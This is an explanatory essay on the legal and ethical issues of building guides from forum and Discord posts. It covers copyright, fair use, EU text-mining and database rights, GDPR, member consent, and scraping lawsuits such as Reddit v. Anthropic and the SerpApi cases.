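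American courts also refuse to protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Otherwise the first person to write "set shift to 5" would in effect own the advice. Lawyers call this merger, and a recent ruling has made its limits less certain. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of single points of law from court rulings. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of headnotes to train a rival search engine. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires, even though the editors generally follow the judge's own language and try to stay within 800 characters.

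Many forum posts are about that long and at least as inventive, so a compiler shouldn't assume that short, practical text is free to copy. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong, and other courts may also disagree with the Third Circuit.

### Copying posts to process them

Making a guide can involve copying posts so that a program can read them, training a model on them, and publishing the finished guide. Copyright law treats these as separate acts, and permission for one doesn't cover the others.

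Downloading an archive makes a copy of every post, even if no reader ever sees it. In the United States, a compiler without permission would rely on fair use, a defence under section 107 of the Copyright Act. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the new use, including whether it is commercial and how much it differs from the original's purpose
- the nature of the original, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction
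- how much the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

Courts have often excused copying that the public never sees. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade won after copying Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google won after scanning millions of whole books so that people could search them. A compiler who copies posts only to extract the unprotected parts has a similar argument.

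The argument failed for ROSS, although its users never saw a headnote. A contractor turned the headnotes into questions for about 25,000 training memos, and the finished search engine returned only passages from court rulings, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters won on 2,243 headnotes. According to Montgomery-Reeves, ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

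A business that copies a commercial help site to launch a rival is uncomfortably similar to ROSS, much more so than a volunteer who compiles a hobby server's posts. ROSS's contractor also used the headnotes because their wording made it easy to frame questions, whereas a compiler needs the posts because the facts may not be recorded anywhere else.

### Training a model on them

Most people who compile guides use a model that someone else trained. But Kou and colleagues trained AutoDoc's retriever on Stack Overflow posts, and a community could train a small model on its own archive.

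In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled mainly in favour of AI companies in cases about training models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the books. He did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies, so it matters how a compiler gets the text. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued offered too little evidence that the training harmed their sales. He thought such training would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

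Chhabria's theory fits forum posts poorly. Members don't sell their posts, so they would struggle to show that they had lost a market. A platform that sells access to its archive could lose sales, but it usually doesn't own the copyrights.

The Third Circuit avoided the question of whether it is fair use to train a model that writes new text, such as a guide. Montgomery-Reeves called the ROSS dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that the company's AI "was not a generative AI", since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI lawsuits. Madigan (2026), writing for an organisation that represents copyright owners, takes the view stated in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative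 AI Defendants Worried*.

The trial judge in the ROSS case, Bibas, found the issue difficult. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) revised his 2023 ruling and decided most of the copyright claim for Thomson Reuters.

### The Harry Potter lexicon

Publishing the guide is usually the riskiest step, because anyone can compare its text with the posts. The nearest American precedent concerns a fan's reference book. Steve Vander Ark ran a website called the Harry Potter Lexicon, and a small publisher, RDR Books, planned to print a version of it. The manuscript had more than 2,400 alphabetical entries on characters, places, spells and creatures. J.K. Rowling and Warner Bros. sued, although Rowling had earlier praised the website.

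In *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008), Judge Robert Patterson accepted much of the publisher's case. He held that the lexicon wasn't a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation or a film) because it reorganised the material for reference and didn't retell the stories. He also reasoned that nobody would read it in place of the novels, and that a novelist has no exclusive right to publish reference guides to her own books.

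But Vander Ark had taken more of Rowling's language than a reference book needed, often without quotation marks. The copying was most damaging to two short companion books, which Rowling had written as if they were reference works from Harry's world. The lexicon could have hurt their sales. Patterson blocked publication and awarded $6,750, the minimum of $750 for each of nine books. RDR published a revised version in 2009.

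A member's pinned FAQ or long tutorial is the forum equivalent of those companion books. It already serves the same purpose as the guide, so copying its wording is harder to defend than copying a phrase from an argument about cables.

In another respect, the compiler of a forum guide has more freedom than the lexicon's compiler had. The "facts" in the lexicon were Rowling's inventions, and Patterson treated them as part of her creative work, but nobody invented the fact that a particular graphics card runs out of memory. A guide to a video game's story would be closer to the lexicon, and its compiler might face copyright complaints from the game's publisher as well as from the forum's members.

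### Rulings on AI-written summaries

American judges have begun to rule on summaries by language models, and their rulings depend heavily on what the original contains. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, held that certain AI summaries of news articles weren't similar enough to the originals to infringe. In October he let novelists continue with a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of books by George R.R. Martin. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his explanation that the news summaries "merely summarized non-copyrightable elements", such as facts, whereas a novel's plot, characters and setting are protected.

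Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* reports law professor Matthew Sag's warning that the October ruling could make much of Wikipedia infringing. The worry isn't far-fetched, because Wikipedia has many plot summaries, but Stein hasn't yet considered whether such summaries are fair use.

In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss news publishers' claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what the publishers call "substitutive summaries". Cohere argued that its model put the facts into new sentences. But the publishers had supplied 75 examples, of which 50 reproduced articles word for word and 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). McMahon pointed to whole paragraphs that the model had copied, so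 her ruling is weak evidence about summaries that do use new words.

All of these were early rulings on whether a claim was plausible enough to continue, but they still give a compiler a reasonable idea of what is safe. Most troubleshooting guides resemble the news summaries because they restate facts. Long personal accounts, such as those on a patients' forum, need more care. The events are facts, but a retelling that keeps the writer's tone, comparisons and choice of detail may copy protected expression.

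The compiler of a guide also lacks one defence that a chatbot's maker can use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World argues that examples of copying obtained by the publishers' investigators should count for less at trial if ordinary users would never get such answers. Any copying in a guide is visible to every reader. However, the compiler can compare the guide with the posts before publishing it.

If an outsider denies having used a forum, close similarities between the guide's wording and the posts may still be evidence of copying. In the ROSS case, the trial court treated the training memos' close resemblance to headnotes as strong circumstantial evidence of copying, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

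Removing members' names creates a separate risk. US law prohibits anyone from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, if they know or should know that doing so will help or hide infringement. Sookman (2025) reports that Stein allowed such claims against OpenAI to go ahead in December 2025. Shipley's idea of dropping usernames from the Banodoco guides could have raised this problem. If a guide takes only facts, there is no infringement to help or hide, so the rule matters mainly to guides that also keep the posts' wording.

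### Share-alike text from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia

Some communities, such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (which includes Stack Overflow), publish their users' text under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA) licences. Anyone may copy or adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the writers, link to the licence, say whether they changed anything, and release any adaptation they share under the same licence or a compatible one.

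Stack Exchange posts from before April 2011 are under version 2.5 of the licence, those from then until May 2018 are under version 3.0, and later ones are under version 4.0. The older versions let people release adaptations under a later one, so a guide that draws on all three can use version 4.0. The guide can credit the posts properly only if the pipeline kept each one's author and link.

Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons share-alike licence applies share-alike only to text that someone has changed "in a manner requiring permission" under copyright or similar rights, and its conditions don't apply where an exception such as fair use does. So share-alike normally restricts only what those rights already restrict. A translation or close paraphrase needs a licence unless it is fair use, but a guide that restates a fix in new words doesn't, just as someone who learned plumbing from one manual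 may write another. Some contributors disagree, arguing that a model's output is an adaptation whatever its wording, because the model couldn't have written it without their text.

A sentence that a model has merged from five answers, with a phrase from each, is harder to classify, and no court appears to have decided such a case. It is also unclear whether a model trained on share-alike text must itself be share-alike. That question arises only if the training isn't fair use, because only then did the developer need a licence.

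The passages that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia without credit are an easier case. Unless an exception applies, they breach the licence.

If a model wrote the guide and no person made creative changes, the guide's new sentences may have no copyright in the United States under *Thaler*. A compiler who wants to honour share-alike can still attach the licence, but other people could then reuse those sentences without following it.

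### Mining and opting out in the European Union

European Union law has specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general fair use defence. Two of these, in the 2019 copyright directive, cover text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital text to generate information. Using a model to extract fixes from posts seems to fit that definition.

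Research organisations and institutions such as libraries may mine anything they can lawfully access for scientific research, and copyright owners can't opt out. Everyone else may mine lawfully accessible text for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly opted out. Owners of online material can opt out with a machine-readable notice. A university can therefore mine hobby forums for scientific research even if the copyright owners have opted out, but a company can't.

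It isn't settled who can opt out for a forum post, because the member owns the copyright but the platform controls the site's machine-readable files. It is also unclear whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms counts as machine-readable now that models can read it. In the United States, Sookman reports, Judge Stein ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file listing pages crawlers should avoid, does not break the law against circumventing technical protection.

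The mining exceptions cover making copies, but not publishing them. A compiler who relies on the exceptions to build a guide can still infringe if the guide reproduces the members' wording.

EU law also protects some collections of plain facts through a database right. This right belongs to whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. On a forum, that would usually be the owner rather than the members. For 15 years, the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the collection. So a guide that put every fix into new words might infringe no one's copyright but still infringe the forum owner's database right.

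That right covers only makers based in the EU, which may exclude American platforms such as Discord. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021) that the reuse must also threaten the maker's chance of recovering its investment. The mining exceptions allow extraction from a protected database, but not republication. A large German forum that pays its moderators and depends on advertising would have a fairly good claim against an outsider's guide that reused much of its archive. A small volunteer-run server would have a weaker claim, since it may have no investment to recover.

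### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its chatbot, Gemini, that drew on Like Company's articles. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) describes the article behind the case, a 579-word piece from July 2023 about a singer's plan to put dolphins in a Hungarian lake. EU law gives press publishers a special right over online use of their publications, with an exception for "very short extracts". Like Company argues that Gemini's answers are longer than that and divert readers from its advertising, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

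On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that the publishers' right protects the form of expression and not the news itself. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice. In his view, whether a chatbot's answer infringes the right to copy an article depends partly on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer goes beyond the facts and reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

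Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) describes the opinion as a setback for Google, although the opinion was more favourable on training. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, but added that the mining exception generally permits training. He also warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

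Forum posts probably fall outside the press publishers' right, which mainly covers journalistic work published under someone's editorial control. Members would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which also protects expression but not facts. A guide could therefore answer, in its own words, every question that people used to bring to a forum, and the forum could lose all its readers and new questions without anyone infringing its members' copyright. In Europe, the database right might do more to prevent this loss, but it protects the forum's owner rather than its members.

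### One post in three versions

Suppose a member of an audio forum writes:

> My amp hummed like a fridge full of bees until I noticed it was sharing a power strip with the router. Give the router its own wall socket and the bees go home. If they don't, swap the signal cable before you start insulting the amp.

A guide could use this post in three ways. The table assumes that the post is publicly available and that the compiler has no permission except where the last column applies.

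| Version in the guide | United States | European Union | If the post is CC BY-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare fact:** "A router on the same power strip can cause hum. Plug it in elsewhere. If the hum continues, replace the signal cable." | No infringement, since this is a method in new words | No copyright infringement, but taking much of the forum could infringe its database right | No copyright licence needed |
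| **Close paraphrase:** "One amp buzzed like a refrigerator full of bees because it shared a power strip with a router. Give the router a separate outlet and the bees leave. If they stay, change the signal cable before insulting the amp." | Probably copies protected expression, with fair use uncertain | Probably infringes if the member's creative choices remain recognisable | Allowed with credit, a link to the licence, a note of the changes and the same licence |
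| **Copied passage:** all three sentences, without comment | Copies protected expression, with a weaker fair use defence | Infringes unless an exception applies | Allowed with credit and a link to the licence |

The close paraphrase is the hardest to judge. The joke about the bees makes it risky, and the guide doesn't need the joke. In the United States, the compiler could argue that the post is factual and public and that its author has lost no sales. But the guide would have taken nearly the whole post for much the same purpose, helping someone with a humming amplifier. A court might excuse one such entry but be less lenient about five hundred, as Patterson was when he considered the lexicon as a whole.

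Copying a short passage can infringe copyright in Europe too. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract can infringe if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

Quoting the post beside each claim lets readers check a guide, but it copies the author's wording, which copyright protects. In the United States, a short quotation used as evidence has a good chance of being fair use. The EU allows quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, as long as the compiler names the source where possible and quotes no more than the purpose requires. Nobody has tested whether a guide with a quotation under every tip would qualify. Linking to an openly available post carries much less risk, but a link doesn't help readers who can't access the server or who arrive after the author has deleted the message.

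## Did the writers consent, and can a platform refuse for them?

A guide can avoid copyright infringement and still use posts in ways their writers never agreed to. Being able to read a post, having permission to reuse it, and having its writer's informed agreement are different things, and a compiler may have one without the others. People who defend such uses often point out that the posts were public, but that shows only that the compiler could read them.

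| Reuse | Who could read the posts | Permission | Did the authors knowingly agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guide built from Stack Overflow answers | Anyone | The share-alike licence | To reuse in general, though few can have imagined a language model |
| Google's use of Reddit posts in its AI tools | Anyone | Reddit's user agreement and its deal with Google | Rarely, since few people read such agreements |
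| The Banodoco guides | Anyone who joined the server | None needed for bare facts, but Discord restricts collection | The project's log mentions no request |
| A lab handbook updated through CHOIR | The lab's own members | A manager's approval | Mostly, since authors can see the draft and object |

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why people may object to the reuse of something they posted openly. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when others pass it on. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. In her view, breaking those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

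Applying the theory means asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what it contains and on what terms it is shared. Suppose a member of a server for people with diabetes writes, "The tape on my glucose sensor gave me a rash, so I put a barrier film under it. My manager at the depot still thinks I'm playing with my phone when I check it."

| | In the chat | In a guide that quotes the member by name | In a guide that keeps only the fix |
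|---|---|---|---|
| About | The member | The member | Nobody identifiable |
| Sender | The member | The compiler | The compiler |
| Recipients | About forty regulars | Anyone, including the manager | Anyone |
| Content | A rash, a fix and trouble at work | All of it | The barrier film |
| Terms | Advice among people with the same illness, soon out of sight | Permanent and easy to search | Permanent and easy to search |

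The quotation breaks the norms of the chat in several ways. Extraction removes most of the problem because it leaves out the person and the story, but it also leaves out the credit.

Nissenbaum thinks a new use that departs from existing norms can be justified if it serves the purposes of the original setting better than the old practice did. People join a diabetes server partly to help others with diabetes, and a page about barrier film helps many more of them than a chat message does. The theory is less helpful when members disagree about the norms. On a server with thousands of members, some will see the chat as a public archive and others as a conversation in a pub, and a compiler will be tempted to side with the first group.

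### What users say about reuse

Nobody seems to have surveyed forum or Discord users about compiled guides, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of how people feel about research. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*. Few had known that researchers might use their public tweets, and most thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission, but their answers varied with who was doing the study and what it was about. In *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021) similarly found that Facebook users' comfort depended on the purpose, the type of content and whether they knew about the collection. This fits Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, and it means a compiler can't rely on a single percentage to estimate how many members would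 object.

People in chat rooms have reacted more sharply. For *"Go Away"* (2004), Hudson and Bruckman entered 525 rooms on ICQ, an early messaging service. Users threw them out of 63% of the rooms where they announced they were recording the chat for a study, and 29% of those where they said nothing. Four of the 766 people they invited to opt in did so.

The setting probably exaggerated the hostility, because the researchers were strangers interrupting a conversation. Four people accepted, but the other 762 didn't necessarily refuse, since people ignore most messages from strangers. A regular who asked the same question on their own server would surely do better. Even so, a compiler who needed every author's explicit agreement would have had almost no material. Treating silence as agreement would have counted nearly everyone as willing.

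Some contributors object to AI companies in particular using their posts. When Stack Overflow announced in May 2024 that it would supply its users' posts to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their best answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of those users. The protesters had released their text under a licence that allows commercial reuse, so they had legally permitted something they plainly didn't want. But they were a vocal few, and their protest doesn't show what most contributors thought.

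### Two billion Discord messages

*Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) released 2.05 billion messages that 4.74 million users posted on Discord between 2015 and 2024, in the largest known test of what "public" means on the platform. The researchers, from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, started with Discord's Discovery page, which lists servers that anyone can browse without joining. In November 2024 it listed 31,673 servers, each with at least 1,000 members. The researchers picked a tenth of them at random and used Discord's API to download every message in the publicly accessible channels.

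They replaced usernames with invented ones and hashed user and message IDs, which turns each ID into a string from which the original is hard to recover. They also deleted display names and replaced any user IDs inside the messages. Each person keeps the same invented name throughout, so a researcher can follow who replied to whom.

This makes it harder to identify people but far from impossible. The wording of the messages remains, and each file carries the ID of its server, so someone could search that server for a distinctive sentence and find its author. Names that members typed in messages to each other also remain. The hash may be weaker than it looks, because the same ID always produces the same string and Aquino and colleagues don't mention adding a secret value to the calculation. Without one, anyone who knew a member's ID could compute the hash and find that member's messages. Aquino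 and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee anonymity in data this rich.

They argue that their work is ethical because Discord's terms treat these groups as public and every user accepts those terms when signing up. This shows that the messages were visible and perhaps that users gave permission, but not that their agreement was informed. Members of a server with over 1,000 people know that strangers read their messages, but few would expect one to download a decade of their chat and publish it as a file.

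Even Discord's permission is doubtful. Aquino and colleagues write that they followed Discord's API guidelines, and *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2025), which accompanies a smaller public dataset, says its collection was "in full compliance with Discord's terms of service". But Discord's developer policy, as revised in 2024, prohibits developers from mining or scraping the service. In April 2024 Discord banned accounts linked to Spy.pet, a site that sold access to messages from thousands of servers. Aquino and colleagues had no such commercial purpose, but 404 Media still reported their release in May 2025 as a case of scraping. Nobody appears to have asked the 4.7 million users in the dataset for their views.

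A compiled guide usually exposes much less than a dataset of this kind because it leaves out most of the chat. But more people are likely to read it. If it prints usernames, as Banodoco's February guides did, readers don't have to work out who wrote what.

### When a member deletes a post

Deleting a post doesn't automatically change a guide. Discord can notify a bot on the server when someone deletes a message, but an archive that a compiler exported last month stays as it was. The compiler has to keep checking the archive against the live server and then find every statement that came from a missing post. AutoDoc couldn't have found those statements because its final summary lost the links between statements and posts.

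When a member deletes a post, the compiler can remove that member's name and link and keep the tip if four other members also gave it. The choice is harder when the deleted post was the only source. A claim that a certain graphics card runs out of memory at 121 frames identifies nobody, so keeping it does the author little harm. But readers can no longer check it, and the author may have deleted the post because the claim was wrong. The safer default is to remove the tip until another member confirms it.

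When someone closes an account, platforms mostly keep the text and remove the name. Discord keeps old messages under the label "Deleted User", and Reddit and Stack Overflow also leave posts up. Similarly, authors who use version 4.0 of the Creative Commons share-alike licence can't withdraw it, but they can ask anyone who reuses their text to remove their names, as far as that is practical.

None of this affects copies that the compiler doesn't control. An archived copy of *Wan Video Ecosystem* would still show a member's name after Shipley removed it from the live page. A company that had trained a model on the guide couldn't easily remove one person's message from the model.

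### European data-protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives members some control even over posts they can't delete. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, which usually includes usernames. The exemption for purely personal activities is unlikely to help a hobbyist who publishes a guide on the open web. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice applied the earlier data-protection rules to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot.

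A compiler needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but most compilers would rely on "legitimate interests". They would have to show that they had a genuine interest, that they needed the personal data to pursue it, and that the members' interests didn't outweigh it. Someone compiling a guide to printers could probably justify including a username as credit, but not a remark about a member's divorce.

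Regulators' guidance on this test is about AI development, but the same test applies to guides. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asks what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include where the data came from, whether it was public, and whether people know that it is online. Most of these would also matter to Nissenbaum. In its June 2025 recommendations, the French regulator also advises scrapers to leave out sites whose operators object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, which is meant to tell people from programs.

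When a compiler relies on legitimate interests, members can object for reasons specific to their situation. The compiler must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Members can also ask for erasure, and the compiler normally has a month to respond. The right to erasure covers only personal data, so the diabetes patient could have the name and the story about the manager removed, but probably not the advice about barrier film once it could no longer be linked to anyone.

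Using health information requires a further justification. One possible justification is that the person "manifestly" made it public, but a message to forty regulars probably doesn't count. The law also makes exceptions for research and free expression, which vary between countries.

### What Reddit and Discord forbid

Members own their posts, so a platform that wants to keep outsiders away from them relies mainly on its terms and on technical barriers.

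Reddit's user agreement allows crawlers that follow its robots.txt file but prohibits scraping without written permission. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Anthropic's lawyer accepted this reading at a hearing in March. Developers who use Reddit's official API also need the copyright owners' permission to train a model on posts.

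Discord's terms prohibit scraping without its written consent, and its developer policy prohibits training AI models on messages obtained through the API unless Discord agrees. Discord also prohibits programs that operate an ordinary user's account, which rules out some popular tools for exporting chat. A server's administrators can install an approved bot to read new messages, but their permission doesn't replace Discord's, and neither replaces the members' agreement.

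Most guides don't involve training a model, so the rules on scraping matter more to compilers than the rules on training. Three current lawsuits concern what platforms can do when someone gets around restrictions on scraping.

| Case | Filed | What the plaintiff objects to | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddit v. Anthropic* | June 2025 | Scraping Reddit against its user agreement | State judge heard a request to dismiss it in August 2026 |
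| *Reddit v. SerpApi* | October 2025 | Getting past Google's barrier to collect Reddit posts | Three of six claims survived in July 2026 |
| *Google v. SerpApi* | December 2025 | Getting past the same barrier to collect Google's results | Dismissed in July 2026, refiled in August |

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Reddit alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent", and Anthropic replied that it disagreed and would defend itself vigorously. Rijo reports an allegation that bots made 100,000 visits.

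Reddit made five claims, none for copyright infringement. It accused Anthropic of breaking the user agreement, profiting unfairly from Reddit's content, interfering with its servers, disrupting its contracts with users and competing unfairly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes a lawyer, Vivek Jayaram, who thought Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because they are harder to prove. Reddit doesn't own most of the posts. Suing for breach of contract also avoids a fair use defence, which applies only to copyright claims.

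Anthropic had the case moved to federal court in July 2025, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. The claim survives if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

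In an order entered on 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson accepted that copyright covers the kind of content found on Reddit, but held that all five claims had an extra element beyond copyright and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains that the restrictions in the user agreement go beyond anything in copyright law. For the claim about contracts with users, the extra element was privacy. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes the court's reasoning that Reddit had obligations to protect its users' privacy and alleged that Anthropic had bypassed the technical measures meant to do so.

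On that theory, a platform could go to court over its users' privacy without any user taking part. But the claim would be only as strong as the platform's promises, and the platform can rewrite its privacy policy.

The order is weaker evidence on preemption than its wording suggests. It decides only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction. Thompson wrote that both companies were "contractually bound" by the user agreement, but Rijo points out that she was relying on allegations Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer.

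Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes its argument that Reddit wants rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act. The argument has some precedent in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where Judge William Alsup dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped and sold X users' public posts. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system over text it didn't own.

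Judge Harold Kahn heard both sides for nearly two hours on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, but Kahn did not indicate how he would rule. No ruling on the request appears to have been published since.

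### One barrier in two courts

SerpApi, a company in Texas, automatically collects Google's search results and sells them as data. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, a system that sends a small test to unfamiliar browsers. An ordinary browser passes the test without the user noticing, while most automated programs fail and can't get the results. Google and Reddit allege that SerpApi got past SearchGuard by making its programs look like human visitors.

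Their lawsuits rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works. The measure must operate with the copyright owner's authority. The law is best known for protecting the encryption on DVDs.

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's whole case on 20 July 2026. She permanently dismissed the claims about the many search results that contain nothing protected by copyright. Other results include licensed pictures, but Google hadn't shown that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. She gave Google 21 days to supply the missing facts about its licences.

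Eleven days after that ruling, Reddit did much better in New York, where a judge largely declined to dismiss its suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accused SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity, an AI search company, of "industrial-scale" evasion of data protections. It alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts from Google and drew on them in its answers. Only three of the six claims survived, but they included the central one about getting past SearchGuard.

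Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains the judge's reasoning on the six claims. SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access because any person can read the same page. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. The judge also thought some snippets of several sentences were creative enough for copyright. Unlike Google, Reddit had described specific licence terms requiring Google to keep others out, which made it plausible that SearchGuard had the necessary authority.

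The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because much of the difference lies in what each company put in its complaint. Search Engine Journal reports that Google responded by filing a new version on 10 August with the terms of several licences, including Reddit's. SerpApi has asked the court to dismiss that version too, and notes in *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time* that Google has dropped its claims about Shopping and Maps.

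The rulings in the two Reddit cases conflict. The New York judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were essentially about copying, while Thompson had held that claims with the same names were not. The rulings may differ partly because Reddit accused Anthropic of breaking Reddit's agreement on Reddit's own site, whereas SerpApi and Perplexity took the posts from Google.

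The New York ruling matters to compilers because it separates how someone got the text, which Section 1201 covers, from what they later did with it. Courts disagree about whether bypassing an access control must be connected to infringement to violate the section, and the judge left that open. If no connection is required, someone who got past a CAPTCHA to read a forum could be liable even if their guide only restated facts in new words.

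PPC Land puts liability at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which could add up to a serious sum for a volunteer. If a court treated each of 1,000 pages as a separate act, the minimum would be $200,000. But Judge Stein ruled in the OpenAI litigation that ignoring robots.txt doesn't break this law.

### Protecting users or charging for their posts

Reddit argues that it is protecting its users, and its best example is deletion. It can require a licensed partner to remove posts that users delete, but it has no such agreement with a scraper. According to Loeb & Loeb, the New York judge took the loss of this ability seriously as a form of harm, because being able to delete posts helps people speak candidly about addiction, fertility or mental health. The argument is stronger for guides than for training, because a compiler that has kept links to the original posts can remove one person's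 tip far more easily than an AI company can remove it from a model.

Critics reply that Reddit sells the same posts. It has licensed its users' content to Google and OpenAI, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the Google deal was worth about $60 million a year. Reddit's lawyers also argued in New York that SerpApi's tool had cost Reddit money by removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content* (2026) quotes an instruction that Google attributes to Reddit and that also concerns who gets paid: "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize the licensed content".

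Both motives are probably real, but cases where a member and the platform disagree help separate them. If a compiler gets written consent from every author in a Reddit thread and promises to honour deletions, Reddit's terms still prohibit scraping the thread without Reddit's permission. If an author objects to Google's use of a post but wants to leave it up for other members, Reddit's user agreement still allows Reddit to license it. In both cases the outcome depends on Reddit's permission rather than the author's wishes. Reddit can therefore protect members who want to delete something, but it can't claim to refuse or consent on behalf of everyone else.

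The other complaint is that such lawsuits close the open web. In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick counts them among companies' attempts to "wall off the open internet and set up toll booths". In a July 2026 post, SerpApi, which sells scraped data and so has an obvious interest, called its win over Google a victory "for all who depend on an open internet". The Next Web notes that Google built its own business by scraping the web without asking. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google says it follows websites' crawling instructions, while SerpApi overrides them.

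Masnick's worry about charging for access applies especially to guides. Google can pay for a licence, but a volunteer who wants to compile repair advice from a few hundred threads can't. If only large companies can afford access, more of a community's knowledge will reach people through chatbots, which compete with the community more than a guide does. But letting anyone scrape wouldn't necessarily keep the web open. Some small forums already require logins because they couldn't handle the crawlers, and a forum that could block crawlers another way would have less reason to require them.

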